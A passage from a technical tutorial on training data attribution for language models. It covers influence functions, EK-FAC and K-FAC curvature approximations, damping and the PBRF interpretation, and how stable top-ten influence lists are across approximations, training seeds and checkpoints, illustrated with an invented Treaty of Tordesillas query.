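Leaving out a layer removes its term. In the two-document example, A leads 1.5 to 1.0, but without the second layer the documents tie at 1.0. Grosse and colleagues included only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention weights and embeddings as fixed. They acknowledge that this probably misses some influence. On average, influence was spread about evenly across the layers they included. Documents with similar wording scored higher in the lowest and highest layers, while documents with more abstract similarities scored higher in the middle layers. A list based on the last layer alone, a common shortcut, may therefore contain more documents that share the query's wording.

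### What a damped score estimates

So far, damping has looked like a numerical repair that moves the score away from the leave-one-out effect. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offer a different interpretation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divide the gap between an influence score and retraining without a document into five parts:

1. Retraining usually starts from the initial weights, but the influence function describes small changes around the final weights. In a network with many equally good solutions, the two starting points can lead to different ones.
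2. Damping penalises movement away from the final weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.
3. If training stopped early, further training changes the model even if no document is removed. The influence function leaves out this effect.
4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from a very small change in weight.
5. The solver computes the product with the inverse only approximately.

Only the last two are errors in estimating a fixed quantity. The first three arise because the score estimates something other than retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes how the final parameters $\theta^s$ would respond to a change in one document's weight under a modified objective:

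$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_n D_n\big(u_n(\theta),u_n(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_n$ measures how far the outputs on training example $n$ have moved. If $\ell_n$ is the loss as a function of the outputs, then

$$D_n(u,u^s)=\ell_n(u)-\ell_n(u^s)-\nabla\ell_n(u^s)^{\top}(u-u^s)$$

For cross-entropy, minimising this divergence means training on the model's own predictions instead of the real next tokens. The objective adjusts the finished model to fit one document slightly more or less, while keeping its predictions and weights close to what they were.

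When $\epsilon=0$, the divergences and the distance penalty are all zero at $\theta^s$, and none of them can be negative. The final parameters are therefore an optimum of this objective even if training was far from finished. The last term of the divergence cancels the slope of the loss at $\theta^s$. That slope is what multiplies the network's own curvature in $R$, so $R$ disappears and the second derivative is exactly $G+\lambda I$. The same differentiation that gave the original influence function now gives

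$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s)$$

Replacing $H$ with $G$ and adding damping are approximations if the target is retraining, but they introduce no error if the target is the derivative of the PBRF. EK-FAC also treats layers separately and uses Kronecker factors, which are approximations for either target.

Bae and colleagues tested this interpretation by deleting 20 random training examples from each model, one at a time. They compared the predicted changes in test loss with retraining from the original initial weights, with further training from the final weights, and with the PBRF. The rank correlations for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits were:

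| Model | Retraining from the start | Further training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero, and none of the correlations with retraining from the start reaches that threshold. The agreement with the PBRF is clear, though weaker for LeNet. In a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text for ten epochs, unfinished training contributed most to the gap. The same problem may affect large language models, because their developers also stop training before the loss converges.

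Grosse and colleagues later checked EK-FAC against the PBRF in a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC's estimates matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and both methods did better than plain gradient similarity. They couldn't be sure of solving the PBRF's objective accurately at that size, so they approximated the solution with many training steps. They also left open how well the PBRF captures the changes in training that researchers ultimately want to understand, and they expected it to miss major reorganisations of a model's internal workings.

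Whether the PBRF is an adequate target depends on how the list is used. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, since neither task needs the exact effect of retraining. But *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* points to another common use, correcting a prediction by removing or editing the responsible examples and retraining. A score that matches the PBRF but fails to predict the effect of retraining is of little help for that. The failure to predict retraining may be less general than the table suggests, since training noise easily hides the tiny effect of deleting a single example. Wang and colleagues instead used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), with half the training data in each subset and outputs averaged over repeated runs. Their more accurate influence scores achieved an LDS of about 0.5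 in many settings.

The two treaty documents' scores are exact at damping values of both 0.1 and 1, but for different PBRFs, so neither order is a mistake. The smaller value lets the parameters move further, so the flat direction counts for more and the dated document ranks first. The larger value allows only a very short adjustment of the model, so the steep direction dominates. Dropping the cross-layer term at a damping of 0.1 also reverses the order, but that reversal is an approximation error. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know the damping value, the curvature matrix and the layers behind a published list.

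## Check whether the list survives a change of approximation

Anyone who can run the model can recompute a top-ten list with another damping value or curvature matrix, without retraining, and count how many of the original documents remain. If a document drops out under an equally defensible setting, its place in the list depends on a technical choice. The check can't prove that the list is right, even if every document remains.

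### What to hold fixed and what to vary

The comparison only works if the model's weights, the query and the corpus stay the same, including any filter and the way long texts are split. The layers and gradient scaling should stay the same too. Before changing anything, it is worth running one configuration twice. If the two lists differ, random steps in the software are affecting the ranking, and no later comparison can be expected to agree better than these two runs.

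Then change one setting at a time:

1. **Curvature matrix.** Compare EK-FAC with K-FAC and, if affordable, with an iterative method that includes the terms between layers.
2. **Damping.** Try ten times the usual value and a tenth of it.
3. **Projection.** If the method compresses gradients, change the number of dimensions and the random seed of the projection.
4. **Curvature sample.** Fit the curvature again on a different random sample of training text.

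The first, second and fourth changes affect the score only through the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient. Scoring one query under six settings therefore takes about as much compute in the pass over the corpus as scoring six queries under one setting. Rescoring only the top 1,000 documents from the first list takes less compute, but it can't add documents that the first approximation ranked below the top 1,000.

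For the invented Tordesillas query, the results might look like this. ASTRA is the method of Wang and colleagues that refines the EK-FAC answer.

| Change from the first EK-FAC list | Documents shared | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| New curvature sample | 9 | 0.82 |
| Ten times the damping | 7 | 0.54 |
| A tenth of the damping | 6 | 0.43 |
| K-FAC | 6 | 0.43 |
| ASTRA | 4 | 0.25 |

Two random lists of ten from the 200 documents about the treaty would share three or more documents about 1% of the time, so the overlap in every row exceeds the topic-matched baseline. That standard is too easy for several versions of the same calculation, which should share nearly all ten.

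The report should also name the documents that appear in all six lists. Suppose two of three such documents give the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas, while the third is about another treaty and doesn't mention Tordesillas, but contains the words "was signed in the year". The third document is as stable as the other two, even though it matches only the wording of the prompt.

### The early dispute over fragility

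Concern about the reliability of influence scores in deep networks grew after Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared the scores with the results of retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with the Iris dataset of flower measurements because the networks were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they removed the most influential sixth of the training points one at a time and continued training from the final weights.

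The rank correlation between the scores and the retrained losses was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it also fell considerably in networks with eight layers. An iterative estimate of the inverse Hessian did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, so most of the failure came from the influence formula itself rather than from estimating the inverse.

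Weight decay and damping both add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, but weight decay is part of the training objective and so also affects the retrained model, while damping appears only in the influence formula. Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to invert the Hessian of the network without weight decay, which was singular. Part of the drop from 0.97 to 0.51 may reflect this mismatch between the formula and the retraining.

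A second experiment used a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With weight decay, the scores correlated well with the results of retraining for the 100 training images with the highest scores, and much less well for 100 images around the 30th percentile. This is mildly encouraging for top-k lists. But the second group's scores lie close together, which lowers the correlation even if the errors are no larger.

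According to Hong and colleagues, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, a 2023 reply by Jacob Epifano and three co-authors, attributes part of the effect to the design of the evaluation and argues that regularisation alone is not enough to make the scores reliable. Basu and colleagues had already noticed that on ImageNet, even the effects they measured by retraining, which served as the reference, were noisy. Bae and colleagues later offered another explanation for mismatches between the scores and retraining in their work on the PBRF.

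### What each step towards K-FAC costs

The dispute left open whether a more accurate Hessian produces better scores at all, since the influence formula rests on assumptions that neural networks violate. Hong and colleagues tested this on the Digits dataset of 1,797 images of handwritten numerals, each 8 by 8 pixels. Their fully connected networks had one to eight layers of 16 to 128 units, which implies about 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, so they could compute the exact Hessian and remove its parts one step at a time:

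exact Hessian → Gauss-Newton matrix → separate layers → EK-FAC → K-FAC

At each step they measured two things. The first was the error of the approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$, averaged over the gradients $v_i$ of the training images:

$$\text{error}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\|^2}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

An exact inverse returns every gradient unchanged and has an error of 0. In the two-document example, using a Hessian that treats the layers separately gives an error of 0.81. The second measure was the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Each setting used 100 random halves of the training data and 50 models trained with different seeds on each half, or 5,000 models in total. Averaging over the 50 models removed most of the training noise.

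Better approximations generally gave higher linear datamodeling scores (LDS). The exact Hessian did best, and the Gauss-Newton matrix was equal or slightly behind. Treating each layer separately came next, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. The LDS of every method fell as networks got deeper. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the methods had similar scores.

The next table shows how much each of the four steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the total decline. In each cell, the first number is the step's percentage of the added error, and the second is its percentage of the lost LDS.

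| Epochs, layers, units | Gauss-Newton | Separate layers | EK-FAC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 16 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 100, 8, 16 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 1,000, 8, 16 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 100, 4, 16 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 100, 1, 16 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 100, 1, 32 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
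| 100, 1, 64 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 100, 1, 128 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

These percentages are shares of the total decline in LDS, not changes in the LDS itself. One passage in the paper describes the 72 as percentage points, but the LDS shares in each row add up to 100. The 47% for separate layers after 1,000 epochs is therefore nearly half of a small decline.

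The loss in LDS was not always proportional to the error in the inverse. After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the lost LDS. The term that this switch discards is largest early in training and never vanishes in a language model, so it is risky to assume that the switch is harmless for language models.

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects, account for most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality. The table supports the claim about error in five of the eight settings, but it doesn't support the claim about attribution quality in any of them, because the K-FAC step causes only 18% to 46% of the lost LDS. Using EK-FAC instead would have recovered that share but not the rest, which comes from steps that EK-FAC also takes.

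No single approximation step consistently lowers the LDS the most. With one layer and 100 epochs, treating layers separately accounts for 9% of the drop in LDS at 16 units, 47% at 32, 25% at 64 and 43% at 128. These differences look more like noise than an effect of width, and the table has no error bars. However, the part of the curvature that links different layers grew strongly with depth. This is evidence against the hope that classification with many outputs makes the layers nearly independent, although Digits has only ten classes, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

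The experiment is also far from a language model because it used no transformers and only one dataset. Hong and colleagues discarded every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.0001 in absolute value instead of using damping, and they did not test other thresholds. Typical damping could hide some of the differences they found, because it reduces the weight of flat directions.

### Moving from EK-FAC towards the full matrix

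For larger networks, ASTRA lets a researcher check EK-FAC without computing the full matrix. Let $P$ be the EK-FAC matrix, $v$ the query gradient and $\tilde G_j$ the curvature estimated on a fresh batch of training data. With the same damping for both matrices, Wang and colleagues repeat the step

$$r_{j+1}=r_j+\alpha(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(v-(\tilde G_j+\lambda I)r_j\big)$$

The bracket measures how far the current answer $r_j$ is from solving the equation, and EK-FAC turns that difference into a correction. If the iteration starts from zero with a step size $\alpha$ of 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps approach the answer for the full Gauss-Newton matrix at the same damping. A researcher can save the top-ten list at intervals and check whether it stops changing.

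One unchanged list between two steps is not enough, and neither is one reversal. With damping of 0.1 and a step size of 1, the two-document example runs as follows:

| Step | Document A (no date) | Document B (date) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (EK-FAC) | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 1.63 |

B leads at the second step, falls behind at the third, and leads again from the fourth onward. A smaller step size would reduce the swings but take longer. In a real model, the random batches add further variation.

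Wang and colleagues found the largest gain in a network with convolution layers, where EK-FAC scores had an LDS of 0.25 and ASTRA scores averaged over several trained models reached 0.6. Some of that gain may come from the averaging, which alone often raised ASTRA's LDS from about 0.5 to 0.6. They also report that averaging helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC, which would make sense if ASTRA's remaining errors vary between training runs while some of EK-FAC's are the same in every run.

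### How well the approximations predict retraining in language models

Two software papers from 2026 report measurements on language models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three pretrained models for one more epoch, only 16 updates each, on 512 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. They then replayed the training 50 times, each time leaving one random passage out of its batch and keeping everything else the same, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 new passages.

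This reference, called trajectory-specific leave-one-out retraining, measures what a passage did in one particular run. Keeping the run fixed avoids the noise that spoiled earlier comparisons, but a different data order could give a different answer. For each new passage, Liu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the scores and the 50 loss changes, and they averaged over the 64:

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
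|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| AdamW-influence, reduced | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The projected version of EK-FAC compresses each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers each. It did slightly better than the full version on GPT-2 and clearly worse on OLMo-3, so a projection size that works for one model may not work for another. TrackStar ranked below both versions of EK-FAC on the two smaller models and between them on the largest. All the EK-FAC runs used damping equal to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, so the table doesn't show the effect of other damping values.

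AdamW-influence follows each passage's effect through the remaining updates of AdamW, the optimiser used for training. The version in the table uses 8,192 gradient components per layer, averaged over ten random selections. Its correlations are higher than EK-FAC's, so an unpredictable reference can't explain EK-FAC's shortfall. The lower values for larger models are harder to interpret, because the models also differ in architecture and pretraining. Small differences in the table mean little, since all 64 correlations for a model come from the same 50 removed passages in a single run.

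In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used a different reference. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and computed the LDS for 50 test passages. EK-FAC scored 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18, each with a margin of about 0.015. SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and approximates the effect within each, scored 0.39. MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of the training run, scored 0.98.

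Liu and colleagues also ran Bergson's implementation of EK-FAC on GPT-2, and it scored 0.68 against their reference. So the same software on the same base model can score 0.26 or 0.68, depending on the fine-tuning and the reference. Their short training run may have suited EK-FAC, because 16 small updates leave the model close to where it started. Noise in the retrained models can't explain the score of 0.26, since MAGIC predicted them almost perfectly.

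Quirke and colleagues recommend methods like MAGIC when the exact order of the influential examples matters. These methods need the training run, so if a developer publishes only the final weights, outsiders can apply the methods to their own fine-tuning but not to the original pretraining.

### What a correlation of 0.4 or 0.7 says about ten documents

A correlation of 0.7 sounds high, but it allows an almost complete turnover in the top ten. Suppose the scores and the true effects of the million invented documents follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rank correlation of $\rho$ then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

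$$r=2\sin(\pi\rho/6)$$

which is 0.42 for $\rho=0.4$ and 0.72 for $\rho=0.7$. A document with score $s$ has a true effect that is normal with mean $rs$ and variance $1-r^2$. The ten highest scores average about 4.5, which gives these expectations for the ten listed documents:

| Rank correlation with true effects | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true effect, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
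| Documents that support the output at all | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Documents in the true top 1% | 31% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Number in the true top ten | 0.04 | 0.7 | 5 |

At 0.4, we can say that the listed documents as a group probably support the output more than random documents do. At 0.7, we can add that most of them are among the 10,000 most influential in the corpus. Neither value justifies calling them the ten most influential documents, relying on their order, or concluding that a document missing from the list mattered less. Even at 0.95, half of the listed documents are not among the ten most influential.

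Real effects may not be normally distributed. If five documents had far larger effects than all the others, a method with a correlation of 0.4 could still find all five. A method with a high correlation could also get the whole top ten wrong. We can't tell from the published correlations which case applies, because a random sample of 50 passages out of 512 would include only about one of the true top ten for a given query, and a random sample of 50 documents out of a million would almost never include any.

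The correlations are also averages over queries. A method that averages 0.4 may reach 0.7 on some queries and 0.1 on others, and you can't tell from a single query's list whether its correlation is high or low.

### Comparing different kinds of method

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods that differ from one another much more than K-FAC and EK-FAC do. The methods use four sources of information: loss gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words. Methods that use the same source mostly grouped together, and the grouping was similar across models and datasets.

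When one method was used to predict which of two random documents another would rank higher, accuracy was consistently above 75% only if both methods had the same source. Across sources, it exceeded 65% only between embeddings and shared words. In the normal model above, 75% accuracy corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.69 if both methods rank in the same direction. Two methods with that correlation would share fewer than one document in their top tens, so agreement on random pairs is of little use for checking a list.

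On measures of agreement between whole rankings, including rank-biased overlap, only the two embedding methods clearly grouped together. The gradient methods did not, even though they start from the same gradients. One of them uses a Hessian correction, but it is a closed-form shortcut rather than EK-FAC, and the models were only fine-tuned through small added matrices (LoRA adapters). The comparison therefore doesn't show how closely K-FAC and EK-FAC agree on a fully trained model.

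Schoenegger and Roth examined some lists of five directly. For each pair among four methods and each dataset, they selected the test examples with the most and least overlap. On a fact-tracing dataset, the lists from raw gradients and BM25 shared at most one document of five, while those from raw gradients and an embedding model shared at most four. They chose these extreme examples for reading, so the counts don't show the typical overlap.

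### When disagreement means error

Two lists can differ because one approximation is inaccurate, because random choices affect the result, or because the methods measure different things. You can usually tell which from the setting that changed.

| What differs between the lists | What disagreement means |
|---|---|
| K-FAC, EK-FAC or ASTRA, with the same damping and layers | At least one approximation is inaccurate |
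| Curvature sample or projection seed | The sample or projection is too small for a stable list |
| Damping | The scores allow the model to move different distances |
| Gradients scaled to length one or left unscaled | One score ignores the size of a document's gradient and the other counts it |
| EK-FAC or AdamW-influence | One score describes a change around the final weights, the other an effect during the training run |
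| An influence score or BM25 | One score concerns the model, the other only the text |

Only the first two rows describe a fault that more computation could fix. In the other rows, a researcher has to choose the score that fits the claim. Someone who wants to know what a document did during a training run has a reason to prefer AdamW-influence, even if EK-FAC and K-FAC agree closely.

Agreement between related methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share errors. K-FAC and EK-FAC use the same eigenvectors and both ignore the terms between layers, so they get the two-document example wrong in the same way. Hong and colleagues found that these eigenvectors matched the true ones less well in deeper networks, and comparing K-FAC with EK-FAC can't detect that error.

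Under the normal model, if two methods each had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the true effects and their errors were independent, their top tens would share about 0.1 documents on average. If the lists share eight, most of that agreement must come from shared errors rather than accuracy, unless a few documents have much larger effects than the rest. Agreement between full EK-FAC and ASTRA is more informative, because ASTRA restores the terms between layers. But both use the same document gradients, so both could miss a dated document that the model has learned well.

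None of these studies reports how many of the top ten documents K-FAC, EK-FAC and the full Gauss-Newton matrix have in common for a language model. Hong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Quirke and colleagues judge the methods by LDS, and Liu and colleagues by correlation over 50 random passages. Indirect evidence suggests that the lists can differ a good deal. Sindlinger and colleagues found question word order in 50.4% of K-FAC's top ten sentences and 15.4% of TrackStar's, so the two lists must have differed in at least 3.5 of ten sentences on average. The two methods also scale and compress gradients differently, so the curvature approximation may not explain all of the difference. Liu and colleagues scored the same 512 passages with full EK-FAC, projected EK-FAC and TrackStar, so they could compute the overlap between these methods' top ten lists without training another model.

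## Measure how the list changes across seeds, checkpoints and queries

A model's weights depend partly on chance. The same code and corpus produce a different model if training starts from different initial weights or presents the documents in a different order. That model has different gradients, so it can produce a different list. Recomputing the list with another Hessian approximation doesn't measure this variation because it keeps the same weights.

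How much variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about what shaped one released model, only that model's training run counts, and a different list from another run doesn't refute it. But a claim that certain documents teach models the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas should hold in any run that differs only by chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as predicting how the distribution of outputs over many training runs depends on the dataset. Under this definition, a document can matter because it makes outputs vary more between runs, even if the average output stays the same.

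### How to run the comparison

The design changes one source of variation at a time:

1. Repeat one run with every seed fixed, because hardware can make even these runs diverge slightly.
2. Change only the initial weights.
3. Change only the order of the data.
4. Change only the batch size, which is the number of texts per update. A developer chooses this number, so the test shows whether the list depends on a training choice rather than on chance.
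5. Change all of them together.

The comparison requires refitting the curvature for every run, scoring the same documents for the same query with the same settings, and saving the top ten. The result to report is the average number of documents that two lists share, next to the number expected by chance. The chance number is 0.5 for lists drawn from the 200 invented documents about the treaty, and 2.5 for lists drawn from the 40 that state its date.

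How often each document returns is more informative than the average overlap. Suppose ten runs differ in everything, and each picks its ten documents at random from one of the two smaller pools. Chance would then produce these numbers of returning documents:

| Appears in | Pool of 200 about the treaty | Pool of 40 with the date |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 10 lists | 2.3 documents | 19 documents |
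| at least 5 of 10 lists | 0.01 | 3.1 |
| at least 7 of 10 lists | almost 0 | 0.14 |

A document that appears in five of the ten lists stands out from other documents on the topic, but not from the other dated documents, because about three of those would appear in at least five lists by chance. A dated document has to appear in about seven lists to suggest that it matters more than its equivalents.

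Ten runs give 45 pairs of lists, but each run appears in nine of them, so one odd run can distort the average. Leaving out each run in turn shows how much the average depends on that run. The report should also give the probability that each model assigns to "1494". If a model from another seed outputs "1506", its list for "1494" concerns an answer it doesn't produce, so a low overlap is expected.

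Most developers train a large model only once because repeating the run is expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of open language models, estimates that training with 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing. It is cheaper to fine-tune one pretrained model with different seeds, but that doesn't measure the variation from pretraining.

### Seven scorers on handwritten characters

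In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) applied this design to small image classifiers. They trained convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 images from MNIST, and the letter A from B, using about 800 images from a similar collection called CoMNIST. Accuracy was between 95% and 100%. For each source of variation, they trained four models and compared all six pairs, using the scores of every training image for 200 test images.

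The table shows their results for the digits. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation over all training images, and the second is the share of the top tenth that two models have in common, which would be 10% by chance.

| Method | Initial weights | Data order | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 / 19% | 0.05 / 17% | 0.12 / 27% |
| Influence function | 0.01 / 26% | 0.07 / 33% | 0.01 / 30% |
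| TracIn, every update | 0.69 / 55% | 0.43 / 19% | not measured |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.83 / 56% | 0.95 / 79% | 0.94 / 75% |
| Representer points | 0.91 / 62% | 0.98 / 84% | 0.98 / 80% |
| Gradient product | 0.66 / 59% | 0.77 / 82% | 0.70 / 76% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 / 55% | 0.96 / 71% | 0.95 / 72% |

Representer point selection compares images using the network's last hidden layer. For every method that uses gradients or hidden layers at a few checkpoints, changing the initial weights altered the top tenth more than changing the data order did.

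Even the most stable rows are less reassuring for a top-ten list, because a tenth of 1,000 images is a much looser cutoff than ten documents in a million. Under the normal model used earlier, two runs with a rank correlation of 0.95 would share only about five of their top ten documents.

For the influence function, the correlation is near zero but the overlap is about three times the chance level. This could happen if some images have large gradients in every run, so that they always land at an extreme of the ranking, but at the top in one run and the bottom in another. Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian and found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot. Their result doesn't show how unstable EK-FAC is at its usual damping. With very heavy damping, the inverse is almost proportional to the identity matrix, and the influence function ranks the images as the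 gradient product does. Heavier damping would therefore have brought the influence function's results closer to the much steadier results for the gradient product, but it would have ignored the curvature.

Leave-one-out retraining, which researchers often use to judge the other methods, was about as unstable as the influence function. For the letters, its rank correlation between runs was at most 0.02, and the top tenth overlapped by 10% to 13%, barely more than chance. Karthikeyan and Søgaard explain that removing an image changes every later state of the model, so the measured difference includes much more than the image's own contribution.

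If we treat a score as a stable part plus independent noise of equal size in every run, the correlation $r$ between two runs is the stable part's share of the variance. The correlation between two averages over $n$ runs each is then

$$r_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For leave-one-out effects on the digits, the ordinary correlation between models with different initial weights was 0.043. At that correlation, 96% of the variance in a single run's effects would be noise, and each average would need about 200 runs for two such averages to correlate at 0.9.

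Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged over 20 models that differed in both initial weights and data order. The next table compares the correlations they measured on the digits with the formula's predictions.

| Method | Two single models | Predicted for averages of 20 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Gradient product | 0.759 | 0.984 | 0.960 |
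| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.238 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

Averaging works as predicted for the cosine and falls furthest short of the prediction for leave-one-out effects and influence functions. Part of the gap arises because the published figures are averages over test images. The rest could come from a few runs with very large scores that dominate the average, which can't happen with a cosine. If so, averaging ranks or scaled scores would work better than averaging raw influence scores. The estimates are also rough, since leave-one-out effects seem to agree better here (0.238), where two sources changed at once, than in any comparison where only one did.

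More recently, *f-INE* (2025) also found that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn gave inconsistent scores when only the data order changed.

### Language models trained with several seeds

Outside researchers can now compare influence lists across training runs and checkpoints without training the models themselves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia suite to ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs use the Pile, a public collection of English documents totalling about 300 billion tokens, and each has 154 public checkpoints. Apparently no one has published a comparison of influence lists across these runs.

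Anyone who attempts one will face three complications:

- Each seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, so the suite covers only the last step of the design. Separating the two sources requires new training runs.
- The training software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Each seed therefore has its own sequences, and two lists of sequences would hardly overlap even if the same documents were influential. The comparison has to score documents.
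- Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in the training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. They take part in 17 of the 45 pairs, so the overlap should be reported with and without them.

The models' answers differ between seeds, which is a reason to expect their lists to differ too. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs' answers to multiple-choice school science questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa reached about 0.5 after 10,000 of the 143,000 updates and stayed there. Average accuracy was similar across runs, so a stable benchmark score doesn't imply that the runs agree on any particular question.

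Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far next-token distributions diverged between seeds in five of the ten runs, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The models became more alike until about update 256, when all of them mostly reproduced word frequencies, and then diverged sharply until about update 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. One of the five seeds produced one of the two unusual runs at 410 million parameters, so typical runs of that size may agree better than the published average.

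Predictions for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" converged well across seeds. For rare tokens, the models' predictions ended up further apart than at initialisation, when they were almost uniform. This suggests that lists for factual queries, which often depend on a rare name or date, will vary more between seeds than lists for grammatical ones. However, predictions were also very similar across seeds for tokens that the finished models predicted with confidence. A date that every run has learned thoroughly may therefore be predicted consistently across seeds, though different documents could still top each run's list.

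### Why another checkpoint can't replace another seed

If the developer has published checkpoints, lists from two checkpoints of one run can be compared without training again, but two opposite errors make the result hard to interpret. The checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their data order, which makes the lists agree more than lists from independent runs would. The model also learned between the checkpoints, which can change the list for reasons unrelated to noise.

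The science questions show the first error. Agreement between seeds stayed at a kappa of about 0.5, while each run's answers increasingly matched its own final answers until the end of training. Comparing two late checkpoints would therefore overestimate how closely another seed would agree.

Real changes in influence can be large. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that models learn in stages and that a document's influence can rise, fall or change sign from one stage to the next. They measure influence as the covariance between the loss on a document and the loss on a query as the weights vary randomly around a checkpoint. If the two losses tend to fall together, training more on the document should help with the query. In the sign convention used here, the score is this covariance, so a positive score means the document supports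 the query.

Now suppose the model is between two stages, $U$ and $V$, with probability $\pi$ of being in $U$. Let $\mu_{m,U}$ be the average loss on document $m$ in stage $U$, and so on. The covariance is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_m,\ell_q)=C_{\text{within}}+\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_{m,U}-\mu_{m,V})(\mu_{q,U}-\mu_{q,V})$$

where $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance within the stages. The last term is zero at both ends of the transition and largest when $\pi$ is one half.

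For example, suppose the covariance within each stage is −0.1 for a hypothetical document and query. Between the stages, the loss on the document falls by 0.4 and the loss on the query falls by 3. At the midpoint the last term is $0.25\times0.4\times3=0.3$, so the score rises from −0.1 to +0.2 and then returns to −0.1. The document counts as an opponent at the checkpoints before and after the transition, and as a supporter during it.

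Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network distinguished animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds. Training on "dog" at first helped it learn about "sparrow" because both are animals, but later hindered it because only the sparrow is a bird. Retraining without "dog" and tracking the loss through the whole run produced the same pattern. When they left an example out for only a short period, the effect was largest if they did so when the score had peaked.

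In language models, they found that the influence of single tokens, such as delimiters, changed suddenly around known learning stages. These results are about tokens rather than top-k lists of documents, and the clearest causal evidence comes from the toy network. Still, the results show that a change of sign between checkpoints isn't necessarily an error.

With several seeds and several checkpoints, you can separate changes due to the seed from changes due to further training. Suppose the final lists of two runs, A and B, share three documents. If A's final list also shares three documents with B's list from halfway through training, the second half of training has added no visible change beyond the difference between seeds. If those two lists share only one, the list probably changed with learning.

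### Sums over checkpoints

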